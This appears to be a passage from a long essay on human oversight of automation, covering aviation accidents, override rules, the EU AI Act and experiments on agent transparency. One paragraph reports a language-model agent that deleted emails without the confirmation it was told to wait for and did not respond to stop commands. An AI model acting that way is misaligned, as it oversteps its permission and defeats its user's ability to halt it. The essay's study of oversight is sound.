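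The pilots who accepted the computer's poor route had still considered alternatives. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions explored more than one general direction on this flight, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically as their own route.

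Sketching also led some pilots to choose worse routes. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, which took eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three of those four had never looked at the wind map. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot drew a route around the whole storm system that used 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable alternative. Layton and colleagues therefore suggest that the computer should find the best route in each general direction and let the pilot compare them. This would use the computer's strength in searching and give pilots a reason to look at the weather, although they might still overlook a better route that the computer had not offered.

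### Are levels of automation useful?

Engineers often describe these arrangements with a scale of automation that originated in work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. In the version that Dekker and Woods reprint, the person gets no help at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to consent and exception. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

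In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of an American missile defence system that automates most of the first three stages but leaves a person in control of the final action.

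The strongest evidence for this division is that errors do more damage when automation recommends decisions than when it presents information. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment in which people chose which enemy unit to engage and which friendly unit to send. Some saw a list of possible pairings with the relevant facts. Others got recommendations, as a full ranking, the top three choices or a single best choice. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Correct recommendations improved decisions more than the plain list did, but wrong ones sharply reduced accuracy in all three formats. Errors in the plain list did not have this effect. The damage was greater at 80 per cent reliability, presumably because people had learned to rely on the advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information handling heavily,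 but should automate risky decisions only moderately unless the advice is almost perfectly reliable.

Critics object that a level specifies who does a task but not how the person and the machine influence each other. Dekker and Woods note that the scale gives no guidance on when a supervisor should intervene or how to move between levels. Miller, in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, points out that each level covers a range of relationships. For example, two systems might both ask a pilot to approve a descent, which puts them at level 5. One offers only "yes" or "no", while the other shows the predicted path and any restrictions it would delete, and lets the pilot change the target altitude before agreeing. The pilot can see and steer far more with the second system, but the scale puts both at the same level. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative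 Robotics*, would instead centre design on interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other.

The objection is right about what the scale leaves out, but designers still have to decide who may act without whose permission, and the scale records that decision compactly. Designers also still find it useful. Van Tuijn and colleagues built their naval system around an eight-level version from NASA, with names such as "task delegation" and "goal delegation" instead of numbers. They showed two naval experts an interface that used only task delegation and another that used only goal delegation. Neither was better in every situation, so they designed a third that mixed the levels and showed it to two more experts, who also preferred different levels for different stages of a decision. Four opinions are weak evidence, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that mixing levels has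 a drawback, which is that the level becomes a mode the supervisor has to track. A supervisor who loses track of it may wait for a request for approval after the boat has already acted.

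## Who has the final say, and who is responsible?

American law makes an aircraft's captain directly responsible for its operation and also the final authority over it. Automation can separate the two. A supervisor may remain responsible for an outcome without having the authority, information or time to change it, a position known as a responsibility-authority double bind. (Dekker and Woods also used "double bind" for the air traffic controllers' dilemma over when to step in, which is a different problem.)

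Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* discusses expert systems, the AI programs of the 1980s that offered solutions in a narrow field. It describes a hypothetical computer consultant that asks its user for data, works out a solution and presents it. The user is responsible for the result and may in principle overrule the machine, but can only accept or reject its answer. If wrongly overruling the computer would have too serious consequences, the user may accept everything. Other users reject everything, perhaps after finding reasons to call the machine unreliable. A human specialist who is given a problem usually takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it, whereas the computer takes over only the decision.

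Woods credits earlier researchers with observing the bind in a 1976 report on industrial automation and a 1980 study of simpler decision aids. He also quotes a complaint about integrated-circuit layout software that does the whole job except for five wires, which the engineer is supposed to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything where it did and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

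A user could check the computer by solving each problem independently, but that saves no work. People who stop solving problems themselves may also lose the skill to recognise a bad answer. Woods therefore wanted machines to give users evidence to help them decide, instead of a finished solution. In later experiments, wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information, which supports this advice.

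### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. The first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode for abandoning a landing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the next 100 seconds:

| Local time | The pilots | The automation |
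| --- | --- | --- |
| 20:14:05 | The first officer triggers the go lever | Thrust increases |
| 20:14:18 | The crew engages both autopilots while the first officer tries to descend | The autopilots begin trimming the aircraft to climb |
| About 20:14:36 | The first officer is still pushing the wheel forward | The stabiliser is close to its nose-up limit |
| 20:14:57 | The approach continues | Stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose |
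| 20:15:02 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel forward | The stabiliser stays where the autopilots left it |
| 20:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | The aircraft climbs steeply and loses speed |
| 20:15:45 | The aircraft has stalled and hits the ground | |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

Two parts of an A300's tail raise and lower the nose. The pilot's wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser, the tail's horizontal surface. The stabiliser also tilts, more slowly but with more power. Pilots and autopilots use it to trim the aircraft so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the wheel. When the first officer pushed on the wheel, the elevators moved nose-down as they should. The autopilots were still commanding a climb, so they tilted the stabiliser the other way, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in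 about 18 seconds.

A push of 15 kilograms on the wheel would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode or the last stage of an automatic landing. Airbus had provided the override so that a pilot could overpower a faulty autopilot, but the autopilot kept trimming throughout. The flight manual described the override as a protection and warned pilots not to use it when the autopilot was working normally, but gave no criterion for telling a faulty autopilot from a normal one.

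Wheels and indicators between the seats showed the stabiliser moving, but the cockpit was dark and the pilots were looking elsewhere. Airbus had originally designed a sound to signal this movement. After British regulators asked it to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, Airbus removed the sound from all automatic flight. The mode display could also mislead pilots. If a pilot selected a new vertical mode, the words GO AROUND disappeared, but part of the go-around function stayed active until the pilot also selected a new lateral mode.

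Crews had struggled against the automation in similar ways three times before. In one case, near Moscow in 1991, an A310's nose rose to 88 degrees and its speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled and climbed repeatedly before the crew regained control. In June 1993 Airbus issued a software change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it whenever the computers next needed repair. The investigators believed the change would have prevented the dangerous trim setting on the Nagoya aircraft.

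The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors, including the crew's poor coordination and late change of control, the missing warning and the uninstalled modification. The captain had twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and the pilots could have disconnected the autopilots with a button on each control wheel. But nothing actively warned them that pushing the control wheel was making the situation worse, and after 18 seconds, disconnecting the autopilots would still have left the aircraft badly out of trim.

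### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

The Nagoya crew knew that their aircraft had an autopilot, but Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new function, MCAS, that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned. During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual and training, reasoning that it worked in the background and that existing procedures would cover a failure, and the FAA agreed.

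MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. On Lion Air 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in just over five minutes, and the captain kept bringing it back up with the trim switch on the control wheel. He then handed over to the first officer without explaining what had been happening. The first officer's trim inputs were too short, and within a minute the pull needed on the control column had risen past 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

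On the previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. After 12 activations they moved two cutout switches, which stopped the electric trim, and turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the trip. Pilots could therefore stop MCAS, but the procedure for those switches was meant for a stabiliser that runs away continuously, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts and paused whenever a pilot trimmed. Several other warnings, all caused by the same sensor, divided the crew's attention. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

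Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that the crew would promptly recognise and correct an unwanted activation in normal flight, so it gave the problem a hazard rating that permitted a single sensor. This is a more severe double bind than the one Woods described, because the designers relied on the crew as the safeguard against a failure but withheld the information that would have helped them recognise it.

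Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that after the accident, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training. Ethiopian Airlines had sent its pilots the correct procedure before MCAS activated wrongly on Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The Aviation Safety Network reports that the stabiliser did not respond to the third MCAS command, which suggests that the crew had used the cutout switches. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and the captain repeatedly asked the first officer to help pull the nose up. All 157 people on board died.

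In *Uncommanded Inputs*, Werfelman (2023) reports that Ethiopian investigators named the "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023) objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. This objection is useful even if the design was mainly at fault, because a designer who relies on pilots to stop a malfunction needs to know how long real crews take to recognise it and what distracts them.

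### What the override rules require

The American rule that requires mode indications, 14 CFR 25.1329, also has three paragraphs on who prevails:

- Paragraph (a) requires quick disengagement controls for each pilot. Those for the autopilot must be on both control wheels, and those for the autothrottle on the thrust levers.
- Paragraph (l) says the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.
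- Paragraph (m) says the same of the autothrottle and the thrust levers, and requires that pilots can move the levers without excessive force.

Paragraph (l) prohibits what the autopilot did at Nagoya. An autopilot could comply by disconnecting when a pilot pushes against it, or by staying engaged without trimming against the pilot. The rule would not have applied to MCAS on the 737 MAX, because it covers flight guidance systems, and MCAS was part of the flight controls and active only when the autopilot was off. A separate rule for functions like MCAS requires that pilots be able to counteract a failure without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react were meant to show that MCAS met this requirement.

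### Should a machine be able to overrule a pilot?

One answer is that whoever is responsible for the result must be able to override the machine. Billings made this argument for pilots, and Boeing has long treated the pilot as the final authority. Its 777 has soft limits, which resist the pilot's action without preventing it. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank more steeply by pushing harder.

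Airbus chose hard limits for the A320 and its successors. In normal operation the computers don't let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g or stall the aircraft. The argument for these limits is that they let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to judge how much the wings can take.

Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines 006, the 747 that dived in 1985. Its captain pulled about 5 g while recovering, which damaged the aircraft but may have saved it. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented that pull. Supporters of hard limits can reply that an aircraft with a bank limit might never have rolled over, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

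Hard limits also depend on correct measurements. On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, faulty data about the angle of the airflow led the computers to pitch the nose down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The pilot's stick initially had no effect. At Nagoya, the stall protection worked as designed but made the situation worse, because extra thrust raised the nose of an aircraft already trimmed nose-up.

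The case for letting a machine act on its own is strongest when the pilot can't act. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, and others fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Such crashes had accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of pilot deaths in the aircraft. In late 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic system that compares the predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

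By mid-2019 the system had saved eight pilots in seven aircraft. One was a student who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft dived towards the ground while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not have responded to a warning.

These figures include only successes, so they don't show how often the system acted unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. Its designers took the objection about authority seriously, ranking avoiding harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions only third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a capable pilot would already have reacted, and a conscious pilot can still override it.

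That seems a better model than either absolute position. The machine takes over only when a person has almost certainly run out of time, and gives control back as soon as the danger has passed. MCAS, by contrast, repeatedly acted on data from one faulty sensor while a pilot was awake and resisting it. Where a machine does have final authority, as with a hard limit, its manufacturer should also take responsibility for how the machine uses it.

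### The moral crumple zone

In practice, responsibility often stays with the person at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had only limited control, and this protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 loss of Air France 447 over the Atlantic, in which the autopilot disconnected and left a surprised crew to fly the aircraft.

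A later death both supports this idea and shows its limits. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the carmaker's emergency braking during automated driving to avoid conflicts with its own system. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

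The driver deserved some of the blame, having watched a video on a phone when they could have braked at any time. But blaming the driver alone would leave the next safety driver with the same job. Uber had relied on one person as its last safeguard, and that person had to watch a car that usually needed no help, a task people do badly.

Blame can also shift from the operator to the manufacturer. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS on the 737 MAX. The settlement followed two crashes that killed 346 people and detailed investigations by several countries. A software agent that deletes the wrong records is unlikely to get nearly as much scrutiny, so its user may be left with the blame.

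### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to settle some of these questions before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Aircraft and cars mostly remain under their own safety laws.

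Several of its requirements concern observability. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Other requirements concern directability. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

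Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This addresses the double bind quite directly, except that neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have for each decision.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and under those dates Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

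### Can the people in charge actually intervene?

Recent evidence suggests that legal authority to overrule an AI system is often not enough. In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. All of them could reject any recommendation, but a single biased recommendation can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many cases. An overseer who sees one case at a time may therefore need a display of the system's overall record to make good use of the power to overrule it.

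A simpler failure occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had asked a language-model agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for confirmation. The agent lost track of that instruction while processing a large inbox and began deleting messages. Yue sent stop commands from a phone, but they did not work, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent. One anecdote does not show how common such failures are, but Yue had more expertise than most users will have and still lacked a working stop control within reach.

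*Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026) argues that an AI system cannot be given responsibility, so designers should work out in advance where responsibility for its actions will fall. It also calls for building human oversight into the wider organisation around the system. For an agent with access to someone's email, that would mean deciding who watches it, what they can see, and whether they can stop it from wherever they are. Even a well-placed control can fail if the supervisor gets so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

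## Does showing more about an agent improve performance?

Researchers usually test observability under the name "transparency". They give people the same task with displays that show more or less about an automated agent, then compare how well people judge its advice, how well they understand the situation and how hard they find the work. More information often helps, but the benefit depends heavily on what the display shows, and average performance can improve even as people become more willing to accept bad advice.

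Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the word "transparent" causes some confusion because engineers in other fields use it for the opposite quality. These engineers call a computer network transparent if its users never notice it. In that sense, MCAS, the function that Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manual, was highly transparent. In the experiments described here, a transparent agent is one that people can see into.

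### What, why and what next

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that has dominated this research. It sorts information about an agent into three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain that forecast is.

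An agent guiding a supply convoy might recommend the eastern road (level 1) because the western one is foggy (level 2). It might add that the convoy will probably arrive 20 minutes late, but warn that it has no recent report on one of the bridges (level 3).

The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive what is around them, then understand it, then predict what will happen. Each of these steps builds on the previous one, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

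They expected extra information to add to people's workload, although a display that calculated the forecasts could save some effort. They did not expect the information always to raise trust, because someone who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. It is better to measure whether people accept the agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Planning for unmanned vehicles

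*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. College students played the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which the students could find in their messages.

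Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure about, for instance how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| What the display showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
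| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The last column combines them, weighted for five right recommendations to every three wrong ones. Students who saw only the plans did little better than the 63 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

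Showing the agent's reasons helped students accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Adding the uncertainty did not reliably change how often they accepted right advice, but it clearly helped them reject wrong advice. Students took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload. They trusted the agent's choice of plan more with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one, but their trust in its analysis of the information stayed the same.

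Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the version showing the most information again produced the best decisions without adding to the workload, but this time people took longer to decide. The layout of the original display may therefore partly explain why decisions improved in that experiment without taking longer.

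### When a better average hides a worse problem

In Mercado's experiment, people got better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but this does not always happen. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. They completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with one that showed how the program had scored each vehicle. If the program had overlooked rain on the route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so an attentive student could spot the mistake.

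With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the program more. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree in general. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more information became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Overall accuracy can still rise in such a case. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, and people respond as follows:

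| Response | With less information | With more information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept right advice | 60 | 70 |
| Reject right advice | 15 | 5 |
| Reject wrong advice | 15 | 11 |
| Accept wrong advice | 10 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions** | **75** | **81** |

In these invented figures, the fuller display prevents ten needless rejections but causes four more wrong recommendations to be accepted, a net gain of six correct decisions. It still does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 2.5 times as harmful as needlessly rejecting a correct one. A convoy that rejects a good route may lose ten minutes, whereas one that accepts a bad route may drive into an ambush.

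Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general willingness to agree. If H is the share of right advice they accept, F the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

In the example, d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.35, so people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. But c falls from −0.29 to −0.83, and a more negative value means a stronger tendency to agree. People therefore agree with wrong advice more often, despite being better at recognising it.

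Outside the laboratory, a person may also rightly override the agent but replace its plan with another bad one, a case Chen and colleagues include. An experiment with two plans can't detect this error, because anyone who rejects the wrong plan automatically gets the right one.

Half of the 131 students also saw a label showing the program's confidence in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the program was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat confident" 60 per cent. These students agreed less often when confidence was low, but they rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice, and their overall accuracy did not improve. That makes sense because advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth taking if one knows nothing else. In McGuirl and Sarter's earlier experiment on icing, pilots who saw the system's confidence were less likely to follow wrong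 advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so disagreeing with it was usually correct.

### How often do experiments find a benefit?

Bhaskara's review covers five early studies, most of which measured only some of the possible effects:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct use of advice | 3 | Lowest with the least information; additions beyond the agent's reasons helped clearly in one |
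| Situation awareness | 1 | Better with forecasts, but no further gain from uncertainty |
| Trust | 3 | Higher in two, though with different kinds of information |
| Workload | 3 | No change |
| Decision time | 3 | Longer in one |

Koen van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a later review of 17 experiments. Greater transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work. But the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had fitted the new information into the main display.

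Statistical summaries are less encouraging than these reviews. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined the task performance results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In a separate experiment by Rajabiyazdi, 24 people used a decision aid to schedule machine maintenance, and there was no evidence that showing its rationale helped them rely on it better. According to the announcement of Rajabiyazdi's talk to TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, different versions of the transparency principle have produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

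A failure to find an average benefit in ten studies means that a designer can't assume one, though it doesn't show that the benefit is zero. Skraaning and colleagues add that researchers have put the same kind of information at different levels of Chen's model, sometimes within a single display. They also criticise the lack of a baseline condition and consider the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model.

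### Why the results differ

Experiments often compare showing more information with showing less, but the content matters more than the amount. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. This advantage disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the report. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have cleared. People made the best decisions when the agent gave only the reason, but they also reported trusting it least then, so a designer who chose a display by its trust ratings would have picked one of the two worse versions.

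In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes from the start. The agent's reasons then helped little, and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Letting people choose how much to see may not solve this. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators who could choose the level of detail were no more accurate than those with a fixed display.

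The benefit of transparency also depends on how reliable the agent is. Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. A more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice when the advice was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable, perhaps because they no longer looked closely.

An agent that is wrong three times in eight is useful in an experiment, but few organisations would deploy it. If an agent is wrong only once in 200 recommendations, its supervisor has far less reason to study the display, even though the supervisor most needs help when that one error occurs.

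People under pressure may use transparency to save effort. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants check an agent's advice with a calculator, at a small monetary cost. Participants checked more and rejected more wrong advice when more was at stake. With a more transparent display, they checked less and decided faster but were no more accurate. Saving this effort is useful if the display lets people verify the advice, but dangerous if it only makes the advice look well founded. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. More transparency again improved their judgement, mainly by getting them to accept correct advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the agent.

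Finally, information can improve performance only if the supervisor can act on it. In one experiment reviewed by Bhaskara, participants watched a robot carry supplies for a squad of soldiers. Forecasts helped them predict what the robot would do, but they had no control over it, so this could not improve its work. The students in Mercado's experiment could only choose between two plans. If they saw that the agent had given too much weight to fuel, they could not ask for a third plan that ignored fuel. Most of these experiments therefore test observability with very little directability, and may underestimate what the two could achieve together.

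By the same reasoning, extra information is sometimes pointless. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. It saves thousands of lives a year without giving drivers an explanation, which they would have no time to read during a skid.

### Do the results hold for professionals?

The students in the 2024 experiment had 20 practice missions, worked on one task at a time, and learned after every decision whether they had been right. Professionals know more, so they may notice what an agent has overlooked. But they also have other work to do and may never find out that a plan they rejected would have worked.

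*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 navigation officers as they interpreted information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and grounding. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. This supports the trend in the student experiments, although interpreting prepared traffic situations is easier than staying alert through a night watch in which the system handles everything correctly.

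The most realistic evidence comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed them what the automation on individual parts of the plant was doing. This automation included controllers, protective functions and interlocks, which might prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed.

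In the third experiment, an automated system carried out the plant's operating procedures itself, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 simulator experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

The experiments don't establish why the third result was different. One plausible explanation is that an interlock has only a few states, and seeing them answers a question the operator already has, such as why the pump won't start. An operator following a system through a procedure has to keep track of its current step, its reasons and the state of the plant, which may take nearly as much attention as doing the job. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that transparency works as well for agents as it does for components. Their warning is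 quite relevant to language-model agents, which also carry out long sequences of steps and can produce far more text about each one than a supervisor has time to read.

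## Do these requirements conflict with autonomy?

Observability and directability conflict with autonomy in one respect. People hand work to an automated agent so that they can attend to something else, and every report or question from the agent takes up some of the attention it was meant to save. If a job takes a person an hour and checking an agent's version takes 50 minutes, the agent saves the person ten minutes, and the person spends the other 50 on duller work.

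The case against checking gets stronger as agents improve. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds every error, and an uncaught error takes an hour to repair. Checking saves time if more than one job in 12 goes wrong. If only one in 100 does, the supervisor spends 500 minutes checking 100 jobs to avoid a single 60-minute repair, and would do better to leave the agent alone.

People who work with capable robots sometimes conclude that the robots need little direction. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) quotes operators from 16 search-and-rescue missions. One said the only difference they would have made was "some very high-level guiding", and that the robots got there eventually without it. But several times, operators could not work out what the robots intended.

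The calculation also depends on the repair time per error staying the same as errors become rarer. If the one error in 100 takes ten hours to repair, checking is worthwhile again.

### Why more capable agents need more coordination

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) accept that reducing the burden on people is a major reason for building autonomous machines. They distinguish two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine a lot of freedom is dangerous if it has little ability, but giving a capable machine no freedom wastes its ability. This happened with early Mars rovers. NASA did not fully trust their advanced capabilities, and a large team of engineers micromanaged them.

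Giving a machine plenty of both creates a different problem, because the people around it may no longer understand what it is doing. David Woods, one of the article's authors, calls such machines "strong silent automation". The seven myths are beliefs that lead designers to overlook this problem:

| Myth | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy is a single quantity | Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can vary separately |
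| Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning development | A mission combines many functions, and people and machines may divide each one differently |
| Autonomy is a component that designers can add | It depends on the machine, the work and the situation together |
| Autonomous systems are autonomous | No machine is competent in every situation |
| Full autonomy ends the need for collaboration | Demanding uses, such as disaster inspection, have needed skilled people |
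| Machines simply replace or multiply human ability | Help changes the task and the skills it requires |
| Full autonomy is possible and always desirable | It is barely possible, and more automation brings new coordination costs |

Bradshaw and colleagues expected machines to remain narrow for the foreseeable future, but language-model agents now handle a great variety of work. Their better argument applies to broadly capable machines too. A colleague who is excellent alone but can't coordinate with anyone is a nuisance on a fast-moving team, and more so in an important job. Bradshaw and colleagues also allow exceptions, such as some factory work. Distant spacecraft are another reasonable exception, because an urgent problem can't wait for a signal to travel to Earth and back.

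A related law, named after the roboticist Robin Murphy, holds that any robot people deploy will fall short of its intended autonomy, and that this will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for the problem. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the law from *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004). A team that expects its robot to need no help has little reason to build good controls for helping it. The law is too strong as a universal claim, since lifts have run without attendants for decades, but even lifts have emergency telephones so that passengers can call for help.

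Greater capability also makes the supervisor's job harder when something goes wrong. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) reports that in 2017 the best self-driving test cars in California went about 50,000 miles between times when the safety driver had to take over to prevent an accident. At 30 miles per hour, that is nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, between takeovers. Those figures are old, but the interval gets longer as the cars improve.

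The failures can also be larger, because people give more authority to more capable machines. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) makes this point and summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. In some, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft was in an unusual state that made recovery harder for the crew. When crews had trouble changing the automation's settings, they took over late and abruptly. Because the re-analysis covers only events in which something went wrong, it can't show how often automation prevents trouble, but it does show why a person who joins halfway needs to know what the machine has already done.

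Greater autonomy may not save money. Johnson and Vera describe an "autonomy paradox" at the US Department of Defense, where investment in autonomy raised operating costs instead of lowering them. They explain that machines can require more staff, training and expertise when they work poorly with people.

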